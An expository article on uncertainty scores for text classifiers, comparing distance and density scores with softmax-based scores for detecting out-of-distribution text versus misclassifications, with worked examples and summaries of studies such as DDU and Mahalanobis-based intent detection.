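# Why distance and density scores detect unfamiliar text but can miss errors on familiar text

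## Two ways a text classifier fails, and the scores meant to catch them

A text classifier assigns each piece of text a label from a fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review, or toxic or harmless for an online comment. In many uses, giving no answer is better than giving a wrong one. Researchers therefore attach an *uncertainty score* to each prediction, a number that should be high when the prediction is likely to be wrong or when the text is unlike the training data. These are different conditions, and a score can detect one better than the other. Scores that measure how far a text lies from the training data reportedly find unfamiliar text well but rank mistakes on ordinary text poorly, while the classifier's own class probabilities reportedly do the reverse. Most of the experiments behind this pattern date from 2021 to 2023, and researchers disagree about what they imply.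 Some think a classifier needs two scores. Others think one distance score is enough if training arranges the features properly, or that the class probabilities are enough on their own.

### From text to features to probabilities

A voice assistant's intent classifier, for example, decides what the user wants. Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) used a dataset for this kind of task, CLINC150, in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*. It has 150 intents and about 15,000 training utterances. Its test set has 4,500 utterances that each belong to one of the intents and 1,000 that ask for something the assistant does not support.

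The classifier itself is usually a transformer, a neural network that represents each word in the light of the words around it. Models such as BERT and RoBERTa first learn from large amounts of unlabelled text. Developers then *fine-tune* them: they add a final classification layer and continue the training on labelled utterances. For an input $x$ the fine-tuned network computes a feature vector $h(x)$, a list of 768 numbers in the base-size versions, and the space of all such vectors is the *feature space*. The final layer turns $h$ into one number per class, $z_c = w_c^\top h + b_c$, and the softmax function turns those numbers into probabilities:

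$$p_c(x) = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The classifier predicts the class with the highest $p_c$. The probabilities over the 150 known intents always add up to one, so none is left for "something else".

### Familiar but wrong, unfamiliar but right

Suppose the assistant has one intent for alarms and another for calendar appointments, and a user says "move my three o'clock". The classifier may pick the wrong intent even though its training data contain many similar sentences. This is an *in-domain error*, a wrong prediction on text from the same source and task as the training data. *Misclassification detection* means ranking predictions by uncertainty so that such errors rank highest.

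*Out-of-distribution (OOD)* text comes from a source, topic or class that the training data did not cover. Detecting it is a separate task, and it can closely resemble text that the training data did cover. CLINC150 has an intent for sending text messages, and Podolskiy and colleagues found that their detector wrongly accepted a request to read a friend's message aloud. It also accepted a question about an actress's age, which the classifier labeled as a question about the assistant's own age. Some of the detector's apparent mistakes were labeling errors in the dataset, such as a plain request for today's weather forecast marked as unsupported.

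OOD detection and error detection have different positives, meaning the cases that a good score should rank highest. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) already treated them as separate problems in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. A question about the weather in a dialect absent from the training data is unfamiliar text, but the classifier may still label it correctly. In that case, an OOD detector should flag the question and an error detector should not. "Move my three o'clock" is familiar text that the classifier misreads, so an error detector should flag it and an OOD detector should not. An OOD benchmark counts this sentence as a negative, so a score that rightly marks it as doubtful gets a worse result on the benchmark.

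How much detecting unfamiliar text overlaps with detecting errors depends on how the text differs from the training data. If a text belongs to a class that the classifier lacks, as the unsupported requests in CLINC150 do, every available label is wrong. But the old labels still apply when only the source or topic has changed, so a sentiment classifier trained on film reviews may do well on reviews of kitchen appliances.

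A deployed system sees one stream of text and does not know which kind of trouble is coming. In *selective classification* it may decline to answer and pass the text to a person or to a slower, better model. Xin, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *The Art of Abstention*, illustrate this with a sentiment classifier that answers "positive" to "I enjoyed movies" and abstains on "I enjoyed movies before watching this". Formally, the system pairs a classifier $f$ with an uncertainty score $u$ and a threshold $\theta$:

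$$\text{output}(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } u(x) < \theta \\ \text{abstain} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues (2025) apply such systems to medical text, with tasks that include predicting a patient's death and assigning diagnostic codes. A wrong code does the same harm whether the note was unfamiliar or familiar but hard to classify, so a system that abstains has to catch both kinds of error.

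### Scores computed from the class probabilities

*Softmax response* is one minus the highest class probability:

$$u_{\text{SR}}(x) = 1 - \max_c p_c(x)$$

*Entropy* takes the whole list of probabilities into account:

$$u_{\text{H}}(x) = -\sum_c p_c(x)\,\log p_c(x)$$

Neither score requires storing anything beyond the classifier. With two classes they always produce the same ranking, because both rise as the probabilities approach one half. With 150 intents their rankings can differ. Suppose the classifier splits its probability evenly between two intents for one text. Softmax response is then 0.5 and entropy (with natural logarithms) is 0.69. If for another text it gives 0.6 to one intent and spreads the other 0.4 evenly over the remaining 149, softmax response is lower, at 0.4, but entropy is higher, at about 2.67. The first text is therefore more uncertain by softmax response but less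 uncertain by entropy.

### Scores computed from the feature space

A *density score* is high where few training examples lie in feature space. The most common is the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far a text's feature vector lies from the centre of a class, relative to how much the training features spread in each direction. Suppose the features have variance 9 along one axis and 1 along another. A point three units from the centre along the first axis has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 9/9 = 1, while a point the same three units away along the second has 9/1 = 9.

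Podolskiy and colleagues compute the centre $\mu_c$ of each class as the average feature vector of its $N_c$ training texts, and pool all $N$ texts to estimate one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records the spread in every direction:

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{x \in c} h(x), \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{x \in c} (h(x)-\mu_c)(h(x)-\mu_c)^\top$$

The score is the squared distance to the nearest centre:

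$$u_{\text{MD}}(x) = \min_c\, (h(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_c)$$

For CLINC150 with 768 features, this means storing 150 centres, or 115,200 numbers, and a matrix with 589,824 entries. The formula does not use the label that the classifier chose, so a text can be close to one class centre, and score as ordinary, while the final layer assigns it to another class. *Gaussian Latent Representations for Uncertainty Estimation using Mahalanobis Distance in Deep Classifiers* (2023) accordingly treats the nearest-centre class as a separate prediction alongside the network's own.

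*Decomposing Representations for Deterministic Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes two variants of the Mahalanobis distance. The *marginal* distance ignores the labels and uses one centre and one covariance for the whole training set. The *relative* distance subtracts the marginal distance from the class-wise one, which discounts whatever makes a text unusual for the training set as a whole.

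The *class-wise Gaussian density* gives every class a covariance matrix $\Sigma_c$ of its own and weights each class by its share $\pi_c$ of the training data:

$$q(h) = \sum_c \pi_c\, \mathcal{N}(h;\, \mu_c, \Sigma_c), \qquad u_{\text{dens}}(x) = -\log q(h(x))$$

Here $\mathcal{N}$ is the multivariate normal density, whose logarithm is

$$\log \mathcal{N}(h; \mu_c, \Sigma_c) = -\tfrac12\left[(h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma_c^{-1}(h-\mu_c) + \log\det\Sigma_c + d\log 2\pi\right]$$

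with $d$ the number of features. The term in the middle of the bracket matters. A loosely scattered class has a large $\Sigma_c$, which makes every point look close to it, and $\log\det\Sigma_c$ charges for that looseness. If all classes share one covariance and are equally frequent, and one centre is much nearer than the rest, the density score is half the squared Mahalanobis distance plus a constant, and the two rank texts alike.

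Separate matrices take far more storage. For CLINC150 they have about 88 million entries in total, compared with roughly 110 million weights in BERT-base. The dataset also has only about 100 training utterances per intent, and a covariance matrix estimated from 100 points in 768 dimensions has no inverse, so the formula cannot be computed without some fix. One fix is to keep only the variance of each feature and drop the correlations between features. *Fine-grained Uncertainty Modeling in Neural Networks* (2020) does this, which makes storage grow linearly with the number of features instead of quadratically. However, it assumes that features are uncorrelated, which is true of few networks.

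All of these scores depend on where training places the feature vectors. Some methods influence that placement, for instance with spectral normalization, which limits how much a layer can stretch distances.

### Ambiguity and ignorance

Much of the argument over these scores uses two terms from statistics. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from ambiguity or noise in the data, and more data of the same kind does not remove it. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of training data or knowledge, and more data can reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person may be equally unsure about both, but a dictionary can resolve only the uncertainty about the word.

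Both kinds of uncertainty are common in text. Shelmanov, Burtsev and colleagues point to toxicity, which annotators label under definitions that can contradict one another (*Hybrid Uncertainty Estimation for Selective Text Classification in Ambiguous Tasks*). Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) give an epistemic example, in which a model trained mostly on English is then used on a language with little training data (*Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*).

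A single list of class probabilities does not show which kind is present. One way to separate them is to collect several predictions for the same text. *Monte Carlo dropout* does this by switching off a random part of the network on each of $T$ passes. Write $p^{(t)}$ for the probabilities on pass $t$, $\bar p$ for their average and $H$ for entropy. Then

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac1T\sum_t H(p^{(t)})}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{H(\bar p) - \frac1T\sum_t H(p^{(t)})}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

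The last term, often called BALD, measures how much the passes disagree. If every pass gives 50/50 for alarm and calendar, the total is 0.69 and all of it is aleatoric. If half the passes are certain of alarm and the other half are certain of calendar, the average is still 50/50 and the total is still 0.69, but all of it is epistemic.

The definitions of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty do not establish which kind each detection task must model or which kind each score measures. Those are questions about how errors and scores behave in practice, which experiments can test. Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues (2022) write in *Uncertainty Estimation of Transformer Predictions for Misclassification Detection* that OOD detection has to model only epistemic uncertainty, whereas misclassification detection has to model aleatoric uncertainty too. A stronger version of this claim equates distance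 scores with epistemic uncertainty and class probabilities with aleatoric uncertainty.

Kang and colleagues also split the expected error on a given text into the error that even the best possible predictor would make and the excess due to the model. Suppose 70% of the people who say "move my three o'clock" mean the calendar. The best predictor answers "calendar" and is wrong 30% of the time. A model that answers "alarm" is wrong 70% of the time, and the extra 40 percentage points are epistemic although the sentence is entirely familiar. In a more drastic example that Hüllermeier and Waegeman reproduce, a classifier judged a scathing film review correctly until someone changed one "this" to "that". It then classified the review as positive, although no human reader would find the altered version ambiguous.

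Unfamiliar text can also be ambiguous. Podolskiy and colleagues use another intent dataset, ROSTD, whose OOD examples are largely subjective or under-specified remarks.

The distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty also depends on the information the model receives. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap with one feature but separate cleanly when a second is added, which removes uncertainty that looked irreducible. Similarly, an assistant that could read the previous turn of the conversation might easily interpret "move my three o'clock".

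### Measuring a score on ten predictions

Most of the evidence comes from two measures, which a small example can illustrate. If we sort ten predictions, two of them wrong, from least to most uncertain, a good score puts the errors in eighth and tenth place, while a bad one puts them in second and fifth.

*AUROC* is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen case that should be detected above a randomly chosen case that should not. Two errors and eight correct predictions make sixteen pairs of one error and one correct prediction. The good score ranks the error as more uncertain in every pair except the one that matches the error in eighth place with the correct prediction in ninth, so its AUROC is 15/16, or 0.94. The bad score ranks only four pairs correctly, which gives 0.25. Guessing would give 0.5. For OOD detection, the same calculation compares unfamiliar texts with familiar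 ones. Papers on OOD detection often also report the *false positive rate at 95%*, the share of familiar texts that a detector rejects when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

The *risk-coverage area* follows the selective classifier more closely. *Coverage* is the share of predictions that the system accepts, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\#\text{accepted}}{n}, \qquad \text{risk} = \frac{\#\text{errors accepted}}{\#\text{accepted}}$$

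Accepting the predictions one by one, starting from the least uncertain, gives the following.

| Accepted | Errors accepted, good score | Risk, good score | Errors accepted, bad score | Risk, bad score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.00 | 2 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.00 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.00 | 2 | 0.29 |
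| 8 | 1 | 0.13 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.11 | 2 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.20 | 2 | 0.20 |

The area is the average of the risk column, and lower is better. It is about 0.04 for the good score and 0.28 for the bad one. A random order would give 0.20 on average, which is the classifier's error rate. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025) call this area the foremost measure for selective classifiers.

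Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that the area under the risk-coverage curve gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence. In the example of ten predictions, the AUROC is 0.5 whether the errors are in first and tenth place or in fifth and sixth, but the area is 0.30 in the first case and 0.15 in the second. Their alternative divides the number of accepted errors by the total number of predictions, and gives an area of 0.11 in both cases. They tested thirteen confidence scores on six datasets, and changing the measure substantially altered the ranking of methods on five of them. They also note that AUROC ignores how often the classifier is wrong.

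Some papers also report the *reversed pair proportion*, which is the number of pairs in which an error looks more certain than a correct prediction, divided by $n^2$. It is 0.01 for the good score and 0.12 for the bad one.

Published areas may not be comparable because papers scale them differently. LM-Polygraph, a software library for testing uncertainty scores, has an option in its risk-coverage code to divide the accepted errors by the number accepted. Without that division, the good score above gets 0.4 and the bad one 1.5. Xin and colleagues report an area of 33.8 for BERT-base with softmax response on MRPC, a paraphrase task with about 400 test items, and 514.8 on MNLI, an inference task with about 9,800. An average of error rates cannot exceed one, so these look like sums over the test set. Dividing by the number of items gives roughly 0.08 for MRPC and 0.05 for MNLI, so the MNLI result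 is better even though its reported area is about fifteen times larger.

Even a properly averaged area depends on the error rate. A perfect ranking of ten predictions scores 0.03 if two are errors and 0.11 if four are. The second score is worse than that of the imperfect ranking in the table. Raw areas are therefore comparable only within one dataset. Even there, a method that retrains the classifier can lower its area by making fewer errors, without ranking the remaining errors any better.

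## The view that strange text and ambiguous text need different scores

A density score compares a text with the training texts, while class probabilities compare the possible labels with one another. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) argues that a classifier therefore needs both. Its method, DDU, measures epistemic uncertainty with density in feature space and aleatoric uncertainty with the entropy of the class probabilities. It uses the entropy only where the density is high. The paper tests DDU on images, but the geometry is the same for text.

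### Two classes and three points

Suppose a network computes only two features and has two equally common classes. Alarm requests have their centre at (−2, 0) and calendar requests at (2, 0), and each class follows a Gaussian distribution with unit covariance. The squared Mahalanobis distance is then the ordinary squared distance. The log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the two class probabilities, are half the difference between the squared distances:

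$$\log\frac{p_{\text{calendar}}}{p_{\text{alarm}}} = \tfrac12\left(d^2_{\text{alarm}} - d^2_{\text{calendar}}\right)$$

The table gives the size of the log-odds without the sign, since only the size matters for confidence.

| Point | Squared distance to alarm centre | Squared distance to calendar centre | Smaller of the two | Size of log-odds | Softmax response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, 0) | 0 | 16 | 0 | 8 | 0.0003 |
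| (0, 0) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (2, 6) | 52 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 0.0003 |

The smaller distance flags the far point, (2, 6), because only about one in 66 million members of a class lies at least that far from its centre. The midpoint, (0, 0), has an ordinary distance, since about 14% of each class lies at least as far out. But texts at the midpoint are equally likely to belong to either class, so even the best possible classifier gets half of them wrong.

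Softmax response flags the midpoint, but it is as low at the far point as at a class centre. For any point $(a, b)$ the formula gives

$$\tfrac12\left[(a+2)^2 + b^2 - (a-2)^2 - b^2\right] = 4a$$

The height $b$ cancels out, so a text's distance above or below the training data doesn't affect its class probabilities. Moving sideways, away from both centres, makes the classifier more confident, as at (20, 0), where the log-odds are 80. Softmax response flags (0, 6), but only because that point lies on the boundary between the classes. Every point at height 6 is far from the training data, yet softmax response there ranges from almost 0 up to 0.5.

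Distance fails in a different way, by giving the same score to a text that is easy to classify and one on which the classifier can only guess. The point (−4, 0) lies on the outer side of the alarm class, and its squared distance to the nearer class is 4, the same as the midpoint's. Its log-odds are 16 in favour of alarm, so that label is wrong about once in nine million cases. The density score from the previous section does slightly worse. It is 3.84 at the midpoint, where both classes contribute to the density, and 4.53 at (−4, 0), so it would send the text with the near-certain label to a person first.

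Some errors go undetected by both scores. Suppose the wording of a calendar request leads the network to compute the features (−2, 0), which are the alarm centre. Distance and softmax response are then both close to zero, and the classifier confidently answers "alarm".

### When to trust the entropy

DDU starts from an ordinary classifier that uses spectral normalization to keep unfamiliar inputs apart from familiar ones. After training, it fits the class-wise Gaussian density in a single pass through the training set, without any examples of unfamiliar input.

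DDU first checks the density of a new input. If the density is low, DDU labels the input unfamiliar and ignores the class probabilities. If the density is high, DDU uses the entropy to decide whether the input is ambiguous or clear. Mukhoti and colleagues suggest setting the density threshold so that about 1% of training examples count as unfamiliar. In the two-class example, this threshold corresponds to a squared distance of about 9.2, so DDU labels the midpoint ambiguous and (2, 6) unfamiliar.

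They check density first because ambiguity is a property of the data source. An input is ambiguous if the source would give it different labels on different occasions, as described by the conditional probability $p(y \mid x) = p(x, y)/p(x)$. If the source never produces $x$, the denominator is zero and the conditional probability is undefined. The network still outputs a probability for every label, but there is no true distribution for these probabilities to match. This argument is strongest for text from a new class. It is weaker when only the source or topic has changed, because some of the new texts are ambiguous between the old labels.

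Density is a suitable measure of epistemic uncertainty because it is low around an unfamiliar input and rises once that input is added to the training set. Mukhoti and colleagues checked this by training networks on 10%, 20% and 100% of the training data in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The average log density of the test images rose from −1,715 to −1,290 and then to −325, while the average entropy showed no steady trend (0.32, 0.23 and 0.27).

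They also report a correlation of 0.96 between the negative log density and the disagreement within an ensemble of five networks, compared with 0.57 for entropy. These correlations are weak evidence because each appears to rest on only three pairs of averages, one for each training-set size. On a second dataset, the average log density was about −270 trillion with 1% of the training data, probably because the covariance matrices were estimated from too few examples.

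DDU's rule sorts inputs into unfamiliar, ambiguous and clear, but it does not rank a slightly unusual text against a slightly ambiguous one. A selective classifier that can send only 5% of its traffic to people needs a single ranking, so someone has to decide how to combine the scores. Shelmanov and colleagues propose a hybrid score that combines them for ambiguous text tasks.

### Why one network can be confident about unfamiliar input

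In the two-class example, the far point got a confident label because of where it happened to lie. Mukhoti and colleagues give a more general argument based on ensembles, which are groups of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. As with dropout passes, the total entropy is the average entropy of the individual networks plus their disagreement.

If an ambiguous input and an unfamiliar input have the same total entropy, but the networks' predictions differ more on the unfamiliar one, then the average entropy of the individual networks must be lower on the unfamiliar input. At least some of the networks therefore have lower entropy on the unfamiliar input than on the ambiguous one, which is the wrong order for OOD detection.

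Suppose half the networks classify an unsupported request as an alarm request with complete confidence, and the other half classify it as a calendar request with complete confidence. A developer who trained only one of these networks would see complete confidence about a request that the assistant cannot handle.

The proof requires that the networks disagree on unfamiliar inputs. If every network gave those inputs a 50/50 split, a single one would be enough to detect them. How often networks disagree is an empirical question. In a small demonstration with one input feature and two labels, five networks all had high entropy where the labels overlapped, but their entropies ranged from low to high where there was no training data. Mukhoti and colleagues also trained 30 networks on CIFAR-10 and gave them photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. The distribution of entropies varied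 considerably between networks.

Even so, entropy was a useful detector. The table shows the AUROC for three pairs of image datasets. The first two rows are averages over 25 runs, in which DDU also used spectral normalization and the plain network did not.

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Entropy of a plain network | Density in DDU |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.944 | 0.979 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.774 | 0.875 |
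| ImageNet | ImageNet-O | 0.507 | 0.594 |

On the first pair, entropy is higher for a house number than for a familiar photograph 94% of the time. On the last pair, it does no better than guessing. However, ImageNet-O comes from a collection of natural adversarial examples, which are unusually hard for classifiers, and density also does poorly on it. "Arbitrary" therefore fairly describes what can happen with a given unfamiliar input and network, but not the average result on common benchmarks.

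Mukhoti and colleagues attribute entropy's good results to curators removing ambiguous images from these datasets. Almost none of the remaining familiar images warrant high entropy, so high entropy mostly indicates unfamiliar input. If this is right, entropy should detect unfamiliar input less well when the familiar data includes ambiguous examples.

### Digits that could be either of two numbers

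To test this, Mukhoti and colleagues built a dataset called Dirty-MNIST. Half of it is MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and the other half is artificial digits that look like a blend of two numbers. To make each artificial digit, a generative network encoded two real digits and decoded a mixture of the two codes. An ensemble of digit classifiers then assigned probabilities to the possible labels for each image, and the researchers drew several labels from them. They also used the ensemble to filter out images that looked like junk. Dirty-MNIST has 120,000 training images and 20,000 test images. For unfamiliar input, the researchers used pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST.

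Entropy separated the clear digits from the ambiguous ones, but the clothing had entropies across the whole range and overlapped heavily with the ambiguous digits. Density in the DDU network, a ResNet-18 with spectral normalization, separated the clothing well from all the digits, but the clear and ambiguous digits overlapped.

The AUROC for telling clothing from digits depended on the network when the score was density, but hardly at all when it was entropy.

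| Network | Entropy | Density |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.842 | 0.714 |
| VGG-16 | 0.840 | 0.890 |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalization | 0.830 | 0.999 |

With LeNet, density did worse than entropy. Mukhoti and colleagues attribute this to feature collapse, in which a network maps unfamiliar inputs onto the same features as familiar ones. Density detects unfamiliar input only if the network gives it different features from familiar input, so the case for two scores depends on how training shapes the features.

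Entropy again did better than the word "arbitrary" suggests. Clear and ambiguous digits are equally common in the test set, so the overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs against each group. The DDU network's entropy has an overall AUROC of 0.83, so even if it ranked clothing above every clear digit, its AUROC against the ambiguous digits would be 0.66. Entropy is much less useful there, but still better than guessing.

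The way the blended digits were made also favours entropy as a measure of ambiguity. Their labels come from the class probabilities of other neural networks, and the researchers used the entropy of those probabilities to choose a wide spread of images. They trained new networks for the experiment, but the ambiguity is still of a kind that a softmax classifier can express. When annotators disagree about whether a comment is toxic, the class probabilities may not reflect their reasons.

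The experiment compares groups of images and does not test how well density separates correct from incorrect predictions. Ambiguous digits should produce many of the errors, so it is reasonable to infer that a score that does not separate them from clear digits would rank errors poorly. The overlap in density does not measure how poorly the score would rank them.

A second experiment with the same kind of data gives more direct evidence that the scores respond to different things. In *active learning*, a model repeatedly selects which unlabelled examples a person should label next. Mukhoti and colleagues used a pool of 1,000 ordinary digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. A model that selected the examples with the lowest density reached 70% accuracy with 240 labels, while one that selected by entropy never got above about 50%. Entropy kept selecting ambiguous digits, whose labels add little to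 the model's training. The difference was smaller when the pool contained only ordinary digits. Reaching 90% accuracy then took 160 labels with density and 245 with entropy.

### Why DDU keeps the softmax layer

The Gaussians that DDU fits to estimate density could also supply class probabilities, just as the pair of Gaussians in the two-class example produced both the distances and the log-odds. Keeping the softmax layer as a second source of probabilities may therefore seem unnecessary.

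Mukhoti and colleagues reply that good classification and good density estimation are different objectives. Write $z$ for the features, $y$ for the label and $q$ for the fitted model. The average loss for both together splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[-\log q(y, z)]}_{\text{joint loss}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[-\log q(y \mid z)]}_{\text{classification loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[-\log q(z)]}_{\text{density loss}}$$

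A softmax layer minimizes the first term on the right, a pure density model minimizes the second, and fitting one Gaussian to each class minimizes their sum. At that minimum, any small change that reduces one term increases the other by the same amount, so the class-wise Gaussians usually don't minimize either term on its own.

An example with three classes in two dimensions and 4% of the labels wrong illustrates the compromise. A model fitted for classification had a classification loss of 0.179 and a density loss of 5.30. Class-wise Gaussians had a higher classification loss, 0.217, but a lower density loss, 4.76. A mixture fitted only for density lowered the density loss further, to 4.71. The Gaussians of two classes have to overlap to represent uncertainty about a label, and the overlap makes them fit the data less closely. The tighter class-wise Gaussians gave a low entropy to an ambiguous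 point that the classification model correctly marked as uncertain.

The conflict disappears when the classes are perfectly separated, which Mukhoti and colleagues regard as rare in noisy real data. It also disappears in the two-class example, where the classes overlap but the features follow the Gaussians exactly, as real features seldom do. With unlimited data, the true model is therefore best at both tasks in that example.

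With spectral normalization, the softmax layer classified 95.97% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and the class-wise Gaussians 95.88%. Their calibration differed more. The expected calibration error, the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its actual accuracy, was 2.2% for the softmax layer and 4.1% for the Gaussians. This is a good reason to take probabilities from the softmax layer, but it does not show that the Gaussians are worse at ranking errors, because a classifier can be overconfident everywhere and still be less confident in its errors than in its correct predictions.

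### Out-of-domain requests to an assistant

A 2021 study by Podolskiy and colleagues directly supports the first half of the claim for text. It compared distance with softmax response on intent classification, using CLINC150, ROSTD and SNIPS. ROSTD has about 30,000 training utterances and either 12 detailed or 3 coarse classes, while SNIPS has about 13,000 utterances and 7 intents. Because SNIPS has no unsupported requests of its own, the researchers left some intents out of training and treated those as unfamiliar, repeating this with different intents.

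They fine-tuned RoBERTa and, for comparison, trained an older kind of model, a convolutional network (CNN) that reads fixed word vectors. The table gives the AUROC for OOD detection, averaged over ten runs.

| Dataset | RoBERTa, softmax response | RoBERTa, distance | CNN, softmax response | CNN, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 0.971 | 0.984 | 0.941 | 0.952 |
| ROSTD, 12 classes | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.952 | 0.981 |
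| ROSTD, 3 classes | 0.992 | 0.998 | 0.970 | 0.990 |
| SNIPS | 0.953 | 0.976 | 0.937 | 0.871 |

With RoBERTa, distance detects unfamiliar text better than softmax response on every dataset. Softmax response is already strong and the gaps are small, but they matter more in practice than their size suggests. When set to catch 95% of the unsupported requests in CLINC150, a detector based on softmax response also rejects 11.6% of the supported ones, or about 520 of the 4,500 in the test set. A detector based on distance rejects 6.8%, or about 310. The SNIPS result is less certain because performance depends heavily on which intents are missing from training. For example, if training includes searching for film screenings but not searching for creative works, the detector struggles because the two intents are so close in meaning.

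Softmax response does well on these datasets, which fits the explanation that Mukhoti and colleagues give for images. Most of the supported utterances are short commands with one clear intent, so few of them should have high entropy. Distance might have a larger advantage if more of the requests were ambiguous, like "move my three o'clock", but these benchmarks contain too few such requests to show it. The comparison also doesn't test the other half of the claim, because it doesn't measure which score better ranks errors on supported requests.

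Podolskiy and colleagues attribute the success of distance to the shape of the feature space. Fine-tuned RoBERTa gathers the utterances of each intent into a tight cluster, and the centres of different clusters point in unrelated directions. On CLINC150, the average similarity between centres was about 0 for RoBERTa and 0.35 for the CNN, where 1 means the same direction. But this does not explain why distance did much worse than softmax response with the CNN on SNIPS, where the centres were further apart (0.15) and the utterances closer to their own centres (0.99) than on the CNN's other datasets. Those similarities come from a single choice of missing intents, so they may not represent the average result.

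Measuring density on the words themselves worked less well. One method in the comparison trains two language models, one on the supported utterances and the other on the same utterances with random words mixed in. It flags a text if the first model assigns it a probability hardly higher than the second does. The method reached an AUROC of 0.914 on CLINC150 and 0.835 on SNIPS, below even RoBERTa's softmax response. The advantage of distance therefore seems to depend on the features that fine-tuning produces.

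### DDU in a library from 2026

The division between the two scores has since become part of general-purpose software. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) presents a Python library of uncertainty methods and a benchmark. The library's version of DDU reports the negative log density of the features as epistemic uncertainty and softmax entropy as aleatoric uncertainty. It has no combined score, so for selective prediction, where the library normally uses total uncertainty, it uses softmax entropy instead.

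This choice follows the logic of the method, but it means that DDU's selective prediction result measures only how well entropy works in a network with spectral normalization. The result would be the same if the density were meaningless, so it is not evidence of how well density ranks errors.

The benchmark's broader results are compatible with the two-score view. Hofman and colleagues used ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50, with three runs per method. A single ordinary network was highly competitive with the specialized methods in selective prediction. Several methods, including an ensemble of networks, clearly beat it at detecting images very different from ImageNet, such as close-ups of textures. Ordinary class probabilities thus seem harder to improve on for detecting errors than for detecting unfamiliar input. However, the methods that did better differ in many ways besides their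 use of density, and none of these tests involved text.

One method in the benchmark, Posterior Network, uses density for both purposes. It estimates a density for each class in feature space, converts the densities into counts of supporting evidence, and calculates class probabilities from those counts. It did worse than the ordinary network in selective prediction and was among the weakest methods for unfamiliar images. A conflict between density estimation and classification could explain these results, although Hofman and colleagues did not isolate the cause. Evidential deep learning, a related method without a density model, also did badly on both tasks.

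The active-learning results from Hofman and colleagues give less support for separating the two kinds of uncertainty. On two tabular datasets, choosing examples by total uncertainty consistently worked better than choosing by epistemic uncertainty alone, and on CIFAR-10 it worked at least as well. They suggest that aleatoric uncertainty is high near the boundaries between classes, where new labels are useful. In the Dirty-MNIST pool, ambiguous digits outnumbered ordinary ones by sixty to one, so avoiding them was unusually useful.

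## One distance score, if training shapes the features

DDU adds a second score to catch what distance misses. Other researchers prefer to fix the feature space. They think distance fails when training distorts that space, so that texts with very different meanings end up close together. If training avoids this distortion, one score from a single network may be enough to catch both unfamiliar text and errors on familiar text, with little compute.

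Two methods put this idea into practice. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) introduced SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process), which builds distance into the class probabilities. Vazhentsev and colleagues instead use the Mahalanobis distance itself as the score and normalize one layer of the classifier during training. Liu, Lin and colleagues claim better calibration and OOD detection, while Vazhentsev and colleagues aim to rank errors, so the claim that one score can both detect OOD text and rank errors draws on both methods.

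### The safest answer to an unfamiliar text

Liu and colleagues first ask what a classifier should output when it has no information about the right label. They treat this as a game against nature, in which the classifier chooses its probabilities and nature then chooses the worst possible truth for them.

Suppose there are two labels, alarm and calendar, and the loss is the Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the truth. A prediction of 90% alarm and 10% calendar has a loss of 0.02 if the true label is alarm and 1.62 if it is calendar. An even split has a loss of 0.5 either way, which is the smallest possible worst-case loss. For $K$ labels, giving each a probability of $1/K$ likewise minimizes the worst-case loss.

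If $a(x)$ is the probability that a text comes from the training domain, the best overall prediction is a mixture:

$$p(y \mid x) = a(x)\, p_{\text{in}}(y \mid x) + \big(1 - a(x)\big)\,\frac1K$$

Suppose an assistant with 150 intents assigns alarm a probability of 90%, but the request has only a 50% chance of belonging to the domain. The mixture lowers alarm's probability to 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5/150, or about 45%, so softmax response rises from 0.10 to 0.55. A request that certainly belongs to the domain but is evenly split between alarm and calendar has a softmax response of 0.50. The formula therefore puts unusual and ambiguous texts on one scale, unlike DDU's rule.

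The proof assumes that $a(x)$ is known. It shows that the best prediction depends on $a(x)$, but not that distance is the right way to estimate it. Liu and colleagues argue that a model needs a good measure of distance from the training data to judge whether a text belongs to the domain. They call a classifier *distance-aware* if some summary of its output, such as entropy or variance, rises with that distance.

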